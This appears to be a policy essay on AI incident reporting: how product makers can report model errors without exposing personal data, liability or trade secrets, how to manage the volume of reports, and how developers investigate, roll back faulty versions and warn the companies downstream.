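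Patients and bank customers have a right to confidentiality, but a developer usually doesn't need to know who they are. A report can quote a sentence such as "The pain has not gone away" without identifying anyone. When the error depends on a longer conversation, an engineer can replace the personal details with invented ones and check that the model still fails. If the developer hosts the model, a request ID may be enough to find the original exchange.

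Anonymising incident reports won't always protect sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover it from data that a company has anonymised. A rare illness in a small town may identify a patient even without a name. US law also bars banks from revealing that they have reported a customer's suspicious transactions. In such cases, the regulator could keep the full file and send the developer only the type of error and the model's version.

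Liability is harder to deal with. A developer that has received a report can no longer say it didn't know about the problem, and a patient injured afterwards has a stronger case against it. The product maker's report may also later help a claimant show that the device was faulty. According to Wei and Heim, people and companies commonly give legal fears as a reason for not reporting, and firms that expect to be sued may deliberately keep fewer records.

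Legal protection can encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But complete immunity would be unfair to injured patients, who may need evidence that only the companies have. Lawmakers could protect the report while leaving the logs, test results and medical records available to the court. They could also withdraw protection from a company that did nothing after receiving a report. Even without legal protection, avoiding reports is risky for a developer, because more people may be hurt before it finds the fault.

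Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies tend to suggest. A product maker that can reproduce the error on the model without its own prompt doesn't have to reveal that prompt. If the error appears only with the prompt, the maker's engineers can cut the prompt down to the shortest version that still produces the error, or let a regulator run the test in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's members are direct competitors, yet they have legal arrangements for exchanging sensitive findings without breaking competition law.

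The volume of reports is another problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes how, within two years of its public launch, the volunteer-run AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that didn't meet its criteria. Developers have far more money, but also far more users. Automated reporting could make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues propose tools that would let AI agents file incident reports themselves, but accept that such a system would need ways to filter out large numbers of spurious reports.

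Bommasani et al. and Gailmard et al. both recommend the usual approach of starting with a short list of serious harms and widening it later. This would limit the number of reports, but it would also exclude the bank's refused refunds, which might be the earliest sign of the faulty update.

Minor errors don't need individual reports, so the bank could instead send one monthly line giving the model, the type of error, the number of cases and the number of conversations. *Indexing AI Risks* treats an incident as a "variant" of a known one if it has the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system. Grouped this way, the 250 reversed messages at the European bank would be one entry with a count of 250. Including the number of conversations would also let analysts calculate the error rate, which complaint databases lack.

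### What the developer does with a report

Few rules cover how a developer should handle a report from a product maker. Developers could reasonably follow the order of work that Chen and colleagues describe at Microsoft, which is to find the responsible team, then look for the cause while limiting the damage.

To investigate the missing "not", the developer's engineers would first confirm which version of the model the product was using, then test it against the previous one. If the new version did worse, they could return customers to the old one before finding out why. Cloud engineers often do something similar. In the Microsoft study, faulty code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker fixes such as going back to an earlier version.

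The developer should keep a copy of the faulty version for the device maker's investigation and for any regulator that wants to repeat the test. It should also tell whoever reported the problem what it found, since companies that never get an answer will probably stop sending reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company already knows the cause. The developer could first reply within a few days to say only whether it had reproduced the error, and explain the cause later.

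Warning everyone else is harder, because the developer knows its direct customers but often not their customers. It would have to write to the cloud platforms and software companies, which would pass the warning to product makers, and they would pass it to hospitals, banks and shops. Any of these companies could delay or ignore it. Regulators with a register of models could send a second warning directly. CISA does something similar for security flaws. Gailmard and colleagues report that a pilot scheme launched in 2022 notified more than 7,600 organisations, which led to over three million vulnerabilities being fixed or contained. If a model has been downloaded, the developer may only be able to publish a notice.

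A useful warning would give the affected versions and dates, an example of the error and a temporary workaround. Product makers also need notice before the developer changes the model again, so that they can test the replacement in their own products. The device maker may have to do this testing before it can safely go back to the old version.

Restoring the old model stops new errors, but it doesn't correct the false summaries already in patients' records or repay the customers whose refunds the bank refused. Only the hospital and the bank can do that, and they also need the dates to know which weeks of records to check.
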